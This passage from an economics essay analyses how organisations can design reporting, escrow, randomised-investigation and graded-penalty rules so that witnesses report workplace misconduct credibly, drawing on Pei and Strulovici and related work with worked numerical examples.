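Written reasons and appeals leave the evaluator with all the information but make misusing it riskier. If the board must name the incident it considers proved, it cannot openly dismiss a manager for probably having threatened at least one person. It can still describe a probability of 0.8 as 0.9, and a reader would have trouble proving otherwise. Written reasons therefore work mainly by making departures from the rule easier to notice. With g = 3, v = 1 and δ = 0.8, the board keeps its rule if outsiders notice at least three departures in four, so reasons that raised the share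 from half to three-quarters would be just enough.

Appeals can add a direct penalty for improper dismissals. In the pressure model, the board with r = 0.8 could not protect a manager who was 99 per cent likely to have threatened someone. If one improper dismissal in five led to a successful appeal, and each defeat reduced the board's payoff by 1, r would rise to 1 and the manager would keep the job. The appeal body must care about the rule itself, because one that shared the board's values and faced the same public would approve the dismissal.

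Appeals can hold a board to the separate rule when it is tempted to convict, but they cannot make it carry out a promised conviction that it no longer wants. A dismissed manager has a strong reason to appeal, while Ruth may have no right to challenge an acquittal, and US prosecutors generally cannot appeal one in a criminal case. If the board promised to convict a fixed share of people who are probably innocent, an appeal would undo that promise.

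Both procedures also conflict with rules that convict at random. A board can hardly write that it dismissed one manager and kept another with identical evidence because the rule required one dismissal in five. An appeal body would call this arbitrary and demand the same verdict for the same evidence. In the one-witness example, convicting after every report stops all offences but dismisses 100 innocent managers per 1,000, giving weighted errors of 900. Never convicting leads every manager to offend, giving weighted errors of 1,000, compared with 189 under the random rule. The conflict is smaller when evidence varies in strength, as in Nurhan and Short's model, because the board can then separate cases by a fixed cutoff and cite it in its reasons.

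### The case for discretion

Any device that stops a board from giving in to temptation may also stop it from using facts nobody foresaw. Suppose Ruth and Omar have both reported the manager, and someone then finds a message in which the manager boasts of forcing "one of them" to work a Sunday unpaid. Neither threat is more than 50 per cent likely, so the separate rule at 0.9 requires acquittal, although the manager has certainly threatened someone. The usual reason for acquitting, that it keeps reports credible, has little force here because the proof does not come from a report.

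Rogoff gives the example of the economist Milton Friedman, who wanted the US constitution to fix the growth rate of the money supply. Friedman did not foresee that changes in payment systems would make the demand for money very unstable, and Rogoff thinks his rule would have been a mistake. Some economists have denied that commitment must reduce flexibility. *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* argues that a central bank can respond to recessions without creating more inflation on average, and need not give in to temptation merely because nothing binds it. A board could likewise depart from its rule only in exceptional cases, but this is difficult because outsiders must be able to tell which cases are exceptional.

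In Barro and Gordon's account of a flexible promise, the ideal government creates surprise inflation when this is especially valuable, as in a war, and accepts surprisingly low inflation at other times, even if this causes a recession. People's expectations of inflation stay low because they can see that the government does both. A board that departed from its rule only towards dismissal would lack this balance, and managers would learn that the rule did not hold.

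Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, ask how much freedom to give an authority that knows things the public does not. One possible answer is an escape clause with an outside check. Halac and Yared, in *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, study a decision-maker who is better informed than the person delegating the decision but biased towards higher actions. If an audit is cheap enough, the best arrangement lets the decision-maker choose any action up to a limit or, when the limit is restrictive enough, request an audit and then take the action the facts justify. If audits are more expensive, it may be better to audit only intermediate actions.

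For the board, the limit would be the separate rule, and the audit would be a review by someone not involved in the case. Suppose that 5 per cent of cases are exceptional, that following the rule in such a case causes a loss of 10, and that full discretion causes a loss of 1 per case by reducing trust. A rigid rule then causes an average loss of 0.5 per case. If a review causes a loss of 2 and the board asks for one only in exceptional cases, the average loss with the escape clause is 0.1. If 15 per cent of cases were exceptional, even full discretion would be better than the rigid rule.

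These figures assume that the reviewer can tell an unforeseen fact from a stronger public reaction to a fact already known. The Rice video seemed to justify a new penalty until an outside arbitrator reviewed the case. A company under pressure would be tempted to call many of its cases exceptional, so its reviewer would need as much protection as the panel.

Discretion also lets a board correct a mistaken rule, and the board can hardly know in advance whether the separate or the aggregate rule will prevent more offences. It can keep this ability by revising the rule at fixed intervals and applying each revision only to later conduct. Managers and subordinates would then know which rule governs their current conduct, and revisions would not affect pending cases.

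## Designs that ask for less commitment

A board that finds a rule hard to keep can sometimes change its situation instead of strengthening its promise. It might lower the penalty, arrange not to see certain reports, occasionally act without a complaint, or adjust the penalty to reflect its doubts. All of these changes still require some commitment, but some require a promise that is much easier to keep.

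### Lighter penalties

If a board cannot resist convicting the managers whom the separate rule protects, it ends up with the aggregate rule, which makes reports nearly worthless when the penalty is heavy. In the 2020 version, Pei and Strulovici propose a lighter penalty as another remedy for such a board (Proposition 3).

With a moderate penalty, the board can act on a single report without deterring every manager. Suppose it dismisses the manager after every double report and after a share q of single reports. The earlier test for substitutes and complements then gives 1 − 2q, which is negative if q is above one half. In that case, the first report raises the chance of dismissal more than the second does, so a manager who threatens one subordinate may as well threaten both. In equilibrium, managers threaten either both or neither.

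This reverses the problem that the witnesses faced under a heavy penalty. If the manager has threatened Ruth, she can infer that Omar is a victim too and may back her up. If the manager has left her alone, she knows that Omar has nothing true to report. She reports a real threat if her leaning towards acquittal is at or below

ω* = b − c(1 − q)(1 − Q) / (q + Q − 2qQ)

where Q is the probability that Omar reports, given what the manager did to Ruth. Without a threat, the term b drops out. Q is higher for real victims, so the gap between the two cutoffs is now wider than b, and a higher retaliation cost c widens it further.

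The next table shows equilibria for b = 1, c = 10, a threshold of 0.9 and standard normal leanings, when one witness in 1,000 accuses the manager no matter what. Pei and Strulovici use the same b and c in a simulation, but these results are illustrative and not from their paper.

| Penalty | Dismissed after one report | Real threats reported | False reports | Managers who threaten both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
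| 11 | 82% | 13% | 1.5% | 54% |
| 38 | 78% | 3.8% | 0.34% | 46% |
| 2,800 | 70% | 0.15% | 0.10% | 86% |

At a penalty of 38, about half as many managers offend as under the aggregate rule with a very heavy penalty, where the rate approaches 90 per cent. But each offender now has two victims, so the average is 0.92 threats per manager, slightly more than under the aggregate rule. Pei and Strulovici describe this as a trade-off between the number of guilty people and the severity of their offences.

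The remedy works well only if retaliation is severe. Proposition 3 guarantees a suitable range of penalties for any positive c, but a low offence rate only when c is large. If c is 1 instead of 10, the penalties that make offences complements leave the offence rate at about 90 per cent or higher. An organisation that protects its witnesses well would therefore gain little from lighter penalties.

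Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, concluded nearly the opposite, that the heaviest punishment is the cheapest because it lets an authority spend less on catching offenders. He treated the quality of the evidence as fixed, whereas in Pei and Strulovici's model the penalty affects what witnesses are willing to say. Stigler (1970) argued for several levels of punishment, so that offenders have a reason to stop short of the worst crimes, but his argument still allows the maximum penalty for those crimes.

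The right penalty is hard to find because it depends on the gain from an offence, which the board rarely knows. Suppose dismissal costs a manager €38,000 and each threat brings in €1,000, as in the middle row of the table. Threatening both subordinates raises the chance of dismissal by about 5.3 percentage points, so the manager expects to lose about €2,000, which just offsets the gain. Another manager who gains €2,000 from each threat would offend every time. The board also has little control over the part of the penalty that comes from a ruined reputation.

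Too heavy a penalty is just as risky. At a penalty of 2,800, so few people report that most reports come from the 1 in 1,000 witnesses who always accuse the manager, a group too small for any board to measure. Without these witnesses, the offence rate at that penalty would be 14 per cent instead of 86.

A lighter penalty removes the need to commit to verdicts, because the board follows the aggregate rule, which it would choose anyway. It must still commit to the penalty. After two reports in the middle row, the board is 99 per cent sure that the manager threatened both subordinates, and it may well want to impose a harsher penalty than it announced. As the Rice case showed, public anger can affect the penalty as well as the verdict. But a cap on penalties is easier to check than a rule that convicts at random, because a single case is enough to expose a breach. The board can also write the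 cap into employment contracts.

### Reports that stay secret until others arrive

The board can also avoid temptation by not seeing a report until others support it. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, describe intermediaries that keep information secret until a set condition holds, such as a second report about the same person. These escrows are meant to help witnesses who would speak if they were not the first, but they also prevent the board from acting on a report before the condition is met.

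The best-known example is Callisto, a US non-profit for survivors of sexual assault at universities. Jess Ladd founded it in 2011, and universities hosted the platform at first. According to the New York Health Foundation, Callisto planned a new product for 2020 that would put victims of the same offender in touch with a lawyer instead of the university office that handles sex discrimination complaints. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger (2026) describe the current version, which opened nationally in October 2023 to anyone with a US university email address and does not require universities to adopt it.

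Callisto users can keep a private, time-stamped record of what happened. Separately, they can enter a phone number, email address or social media account that identifies the offender. If two people enter the same identifier, a legal options counsellor reviews the match and then contacts each person individually. The users then decide whether to meet, complain formally or do nothing. The American Economic Association launched a similar "Reporting Lockbox" for its members in January 2024.

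In 2020, Pei and Strulovici described Callisto as a service that makes a report official once two victims name the same person. The current version instead tells matched survivors about each other, and the university learns nothing unless they choose to tell it. Callisto therefore does not bind any evaluator to a two-report threshold. A university could still punish someone on a single report made directly to it, or take no action after two.

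### An escrow inside a firm

In a chapter of the 2024 thesis, Alexander Hirsch and Huey study an escrow that does bind the evaluator. A firm promises to fire a manager if enough employees report misconduct. The manager has a fixed tendency to mistreat people, which the rule does not change. The employees and the firm both want as little future misconduct as possible, and nobody holds a grudge.

In one of their examples, the manager deals with each of 20 employees once. The firm initially expects the manager to mistreat five people in seven, whereas a replacement would mistreat one in two. After k incidents, the firm's estimate for the present manager is

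(5 + k) / 27

so it would like to fire the manager after nine or more incidents. If reporting is free, an escrow that opens at nine reports brings out the truth. An employee's report matters only if exactly eight others have reported, and in that case a true report leads to the decision that both the firm and the employee want.

A small burden on those who report can upset this. In one example, the escrow opens at 11 reports, so an employee is decisive only if exactly ten others report. Mistreated employees think badly of the manager and expect many colleagues to report anyway, so they put their chance of being decisive at 4.6 per cent. Well-treated employees put it at 8.4 per cent. If they are decisive, mistreated employees expect replacing the manager to lower the risk of future mistreatment by 9.3 percentage points, while well-treated employees expect a reduction of 5.6 points.

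Multiplying these figures gives an expected benefit of 0.0042 for a true report and 0.0047 for a false one, on a scale where each incident causes a harm of 1. Any burden of reporting light enough for victims to report therefore makes false reports worthwhile too. The same is true if the escrow opens at 12 or 13 reports, whatever the burden.

Hirsch and Huey find that choosing between two opening points at random can help. At a reporting cost of 0.0027, no single opening point leads to honest reports, but an escrow that opens at ten reports with 65 per cent probability and at 11 otherwise does. (Huey gives the cost as 0.01, but the thesis's formula for the chance of being decisive leads to 0.0027.)

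In the model, the firm has to commit to keeping managers who receive fewer than the required number of reports. At a cost of 0.0015, for example, employees report honestly only if the escrow opens at ten reports. A firm that could see nine reports would estimate that the manager mistreats 52 per cent of people, slightly more than a replacement would, and would want to replace the manager despite its commitment. If the escrow reveals only that there were fewer than ten reports, the average estimate is 46 per cent, and the firm is content to keep the manager.

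Keeping the count secret can thus replace commitment, but only in some cases. If the escrow opened at 12 reports, the estimate for managers who fell short would be 51 per cent, and the firm would rather fire the manager at once than use the escrow. Secrecy also doesn't help a board that has announced the separate rule, because that board is most tempted after two reports, when the escrow is already open.

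### False reports, leaks and repeat offenders

Pei and Strulovici doubt escrows mainly because of grudges, which Hirsch and Huey leave out. An employee who dislikes the manager can file a false report in secret and hope that somebody else will file one too. If filing carries no risk, witnesses behave as they did in the one-witness model without retaliation. With b = 1, 84 per cent of real victims report, but so do half of the people who are not victims. A board with a threshold of 0.9 that convicts only after two reports then faces an offence rate of 84 per cent, hardly better than without the escrow. Pei and Strulovici conclude that hiding lone reports can never make reports highly informative and offences rare.

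Leaks are the opposite problem. If a witness would suffer a loss of 1 from retaliation and a lone report has a 1 per cent chance of getting out, the expected loss is 0.01. The earlier example of how the aggregate rule fails used this value, and its informativeness ratio was only 1.5 at a penalty of 23,000. When reports rarely succeed, even a small risk of exposure strongly affects whether a witness files one.

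Other models also suggest that escrows may not always help. As Huey explains, Lee and Suen find that false accusers are more inclined to delay than victims, who are more confident that others will support them. An escrow makes it easy for false accusers to file early, so early reports become less credible. In Cheng and Hsiaw's model, an escrow can increase or decrease reporting, depending on how much people value filing a report that nobody else sees.

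Callisto's current design addresses part of the first objection. A false match has no effect on the accused unless the person who filed it talks to the counsellor and makes a formal complaint, with all the usual risks. Assailants can also abuse the system. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger report that assailants often enter their own social media accounts, so the counsellor has to check that each report is genuine before telling anyone about a match.

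Arrieta and Crivellini Eger think that more reporting is worth some extra false accusations, because about 80 per cent of assaults go unreported, while an estimated 2 to 10 per cent of reports are false. But this estimate doesn't show how many false reports people would make if reporting had almost no downside for them. They also cite Callisto's own figures, in which early users were six times more likely to report an assault, but people who sign up may already be more willing to report than others.

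The value of an escrow depends heavily on how many offenders have several victims. Callisto relies on research by Lisak and Miller (2002), which attributes about 90 per cent of assaults at universities to repeat offenders, who average nearly six victims each. According to CU Independent's *Anonymous repeat offender detection service connects survivors* (2023), critics have questioned this work because it did not focus on college students. A university official who handles such complaints told the paper she was not confident that some of the claims were based on actual data. A Callisto representative acknowledged the problems with the research but maintained that serial offenders commit the vast majority of assaults.

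Hirsch and Huey assume that the escrow does not change managers' behaviour, and they cite surveys in which many offenders admit to several assaults. But in Pei and Strulovici's model, an offender who knows that punishment requires two reports stops at one victim, so the escrow opens only if somebody makes a false report. An escrow should therefore work better against people who act on impulse or don't know about it than against those who plan around it. It also does little for an offender's only victim. Pei and Strulovici quote a human rights researcher who worries that Callisto may reinforce the attitude that women need corroboration before anyone believes them.

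### Acting without a report

If the board investigates a manager only after a complaint, and only Ruth could have complained, the investigation identifies her even if the board keeps her complaint secret. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, study this problem with a single potential whistleblower whom the accused can threaten with retaliation. They propose weakening the link between reports and action, so the evaluator must sometimes act even when nobody has reported anything.

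An invented example shows why this makes intimidation harder. A manager threatens to retaliate against Ruth if there is any investigation. If the board investigates only after a report, Ruth keeps quiet, no investigation follows, and the manager never has to carry out the threat. But if the board also investigates one silent team in ten, the manager has to retaliate one time in ten to keep the threat credible, even when Ruth says nothing. If the manager loses 15 by retaliating, perhaps because it creates new evidence, the expected loss from intimidation is 1.5, which is more than the gain of 1 from the original offence.

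A board can also blur the reports themselves, a method known as garbling. Suppose 50 of 1,000 employees complain about their managers, and software records a complaint for one in five of the other 950. The file then contains 240 complaints, of which only 50, or about 21 per cent, are real. A manager who finds out that the file contains a complaint from Ruth still doesn't know whether she made it. The firm can nevertheless recover the true total, because it knows how many complaints the software adds on average:

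(240 − 0.2 × 1,000) / 0.8 = 50

Huey mentions two later studies of garbled reporting, by Chassang and Zehnder (2019) and by Boudreau, Chassang, González-Torres and Heath (2023), who applied the idea in a field experiment on harassment.

The method protects witnesses by weakening the evidence. In the first example with Ruth, 60 per cent of victims and 5 per cent of the others reported, a ratio of 12. If the software records a complaint for one in five of those who stay silent, the shares rise to 68 and 24 per cent, and the ratio falls to 2.8. A recorded complaint raises the probability of guilt from 10 to only 24 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for an ordinary report. Garbling may still be worthwhile if it persuades enough frightened people to answer honestly, but the resulting records are better for surveys and inspections than for dismissals.

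Random investigations have the same commitment problem as tax audits. Once a team has stayed silent, the board would rather save time and spare an innocent manager the trouble than investigate. Adding false complaints to the file reduces this temptation, because the board can't tell which complaints are real and so can't investigate only those. It will follow up every recorded complaint if a 24 per cent chance of guilt is enough to justify an investigation. A board that only investigated would easily accept that threshold, but one that had to dismiss people at random to protect witnesses would need a great deal of commitment.

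### Penalties that reflect doubt

Pei and Strulovici's evaluator must either convict or acquit, so small differences in the evidence matter a great deal. Siegel and Strulovici (2016), in *Improving Criminal Trials by Reflecting Residual Doubt*, propose a third verdict. The court would convict the same people as before but split them into two groups, with a lighter sentence for those whose guilt is more doubtful.

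Suppose a court convicts 90 guilty and 10 innocent people and sentences each to ten years. The evidence is weaker against 38 of them, of whom 30 are guilty and 8 innocent. Of the other 62, 60 are guilty and 2 innocent. The court now takes two years off each sentence in the first group and adds one year to each in the second. The guilty serve 60 fewer years in the first group and 60 more in the second, so their total stays the same. The innocent serve 16 fewer years in the first group and 2 more in the second, which reduces their total from 100 years to 86.

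Siegel and Strulovici prove that some change of this kind is always an improvement if the original sentence is lower than would be best for someone who is certainly guilty. The change need not encourage crime, since in the example the guilty face the same expected punishment as before and the innocent face less. They also find that a third verdict generally makes additional evidence more valuable, which addresses the worry that courts would become careless if they could compromise.

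They also show that a well-chosen plea bargain can do better than any number of verdicts, as long as guilty and innocent people dislike punishment equally. But as in their later work, the ideal plea scheme requires the court to convict people it knows are innocent. A graded verdict requires much less commitment, because it moves each sentence in the direction the evidence suggests.

An evaluator could go further and let the penalty rise continuously with the probability of guilt. Huey finds that someone who cares only about giving each person the right punishment, and who can choose any sentence, never acquits anyone. The sentence is the probability of guilt multiplied by the punishment a guilty person deserves. In this model, the loss from a wrong sentence grows with the square of the error, which makes moderate sentences attractive in doubtful cases.

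This makes a striking difference in the one-witness example, where a manager gains 1 from an offence and loses 10 from dismissal. Without commitment and with a threshold of 0.9, 60 per cent of managers offended. Suppose the board instead imposes a penalty of 10p on a reported manager, where p is the probability of guilt, and no penalty without a report. With reporting rates of 0.6 and 0.1, the manager compares

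- offending: 1 − 0.6 × 10p = 1 − 6p
- abstaining: −0.1 × 10p = −p

These are equal when p is 0.2, and a report produces that probability when only 4 per cent of managers offend. A heavier penalty now also helps. If the full penalty were 20, the offence rate would fall to about 2 per cent.

The board needs no commitment here, because it wants to impose a small penalty on someone who is probably innocent. But four out of five penalised managers are innocent, though each loses 2 instead of 10. On the earlier scale, the weighted errors come to 208 per 1,000 managers, compared with 600 for the threshold without commitment and 189 for the committed rule. However, a board that added up errors on that scale would see no benefit in a moderate penalty and would go back to imposing the full penalty or none.

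Grading can also soften non-monotone outcomes, depending on what the board grades. The table applies a threshold of 50 per cent to the two defendants from the earlier example. Defendant 1 is 49.5 per cent likely to have committed each of two offences, and Defendant 2 is 51 per cent likely to have committed one. Each penalty is a share of the full penalty for one offence.

| How the evaluator sets the penalty | Defendant 1 | Defendant 2 |
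|---|---|---|
| Separate rule, all or nothing | 0% | 100% |
| In proportion to the most probable offence | 49.5% | 51% |
| In proportion to each offence, then added up | 99% | 51% |

The second method nearly closes the gap but is still more lenient to the person who is more likely to be guilty. The third puts the two people in the right order. It also removes most of the oddity in the case where Omar's report helped the manager. After the second report, the probability of the most likely offence falls sharply, but the sum of the two probabilities rises from 98 to 99 per cent.

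Siegel and Strulovici's third verdict would do less for these two defendants. It divides only the people the court already convicts, so Defendant 2 might receive a lighter sentence, but Defendant 1 would still go free. They also consider a system without this restriction, which would generally punish some people who are now acquitted. That system could punish Defendant 1, but it would also punish more innocent people.

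Adding up a penalty for each offence is also attractive because it resembles the linear rule without the lottery. If managers choose their victims independently, Omar's report does not affect the penalty for threatening Ruth, and the second offence adds as much to the expected penalty as the first. Managers with the same evidence against them would receive the same penalty, which the board could explain in writing. This is only an analogy. Pei and Strulovici do not analyse such a rule, and a board that imposed penalties in proportion to its beliefs would convict far more often than their linear rule allows.

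The main difficulty for witnesses is that a manager who receives a small penalty keeps the job and can still retaliate. A fine may even provoke retaliation without giving Ruth any of the protection that a dismissal would. Transferring the manager to another team would protect her better, but the severity of a transfer cannot be adjusted. Smith also objects that people do not blame one another in proportion to the evidence. Current US practice is consistent with this to some extent, since, as Huey notes, courts do not consider how likely it is that the defendant committed the crime in ordinary sentencing.
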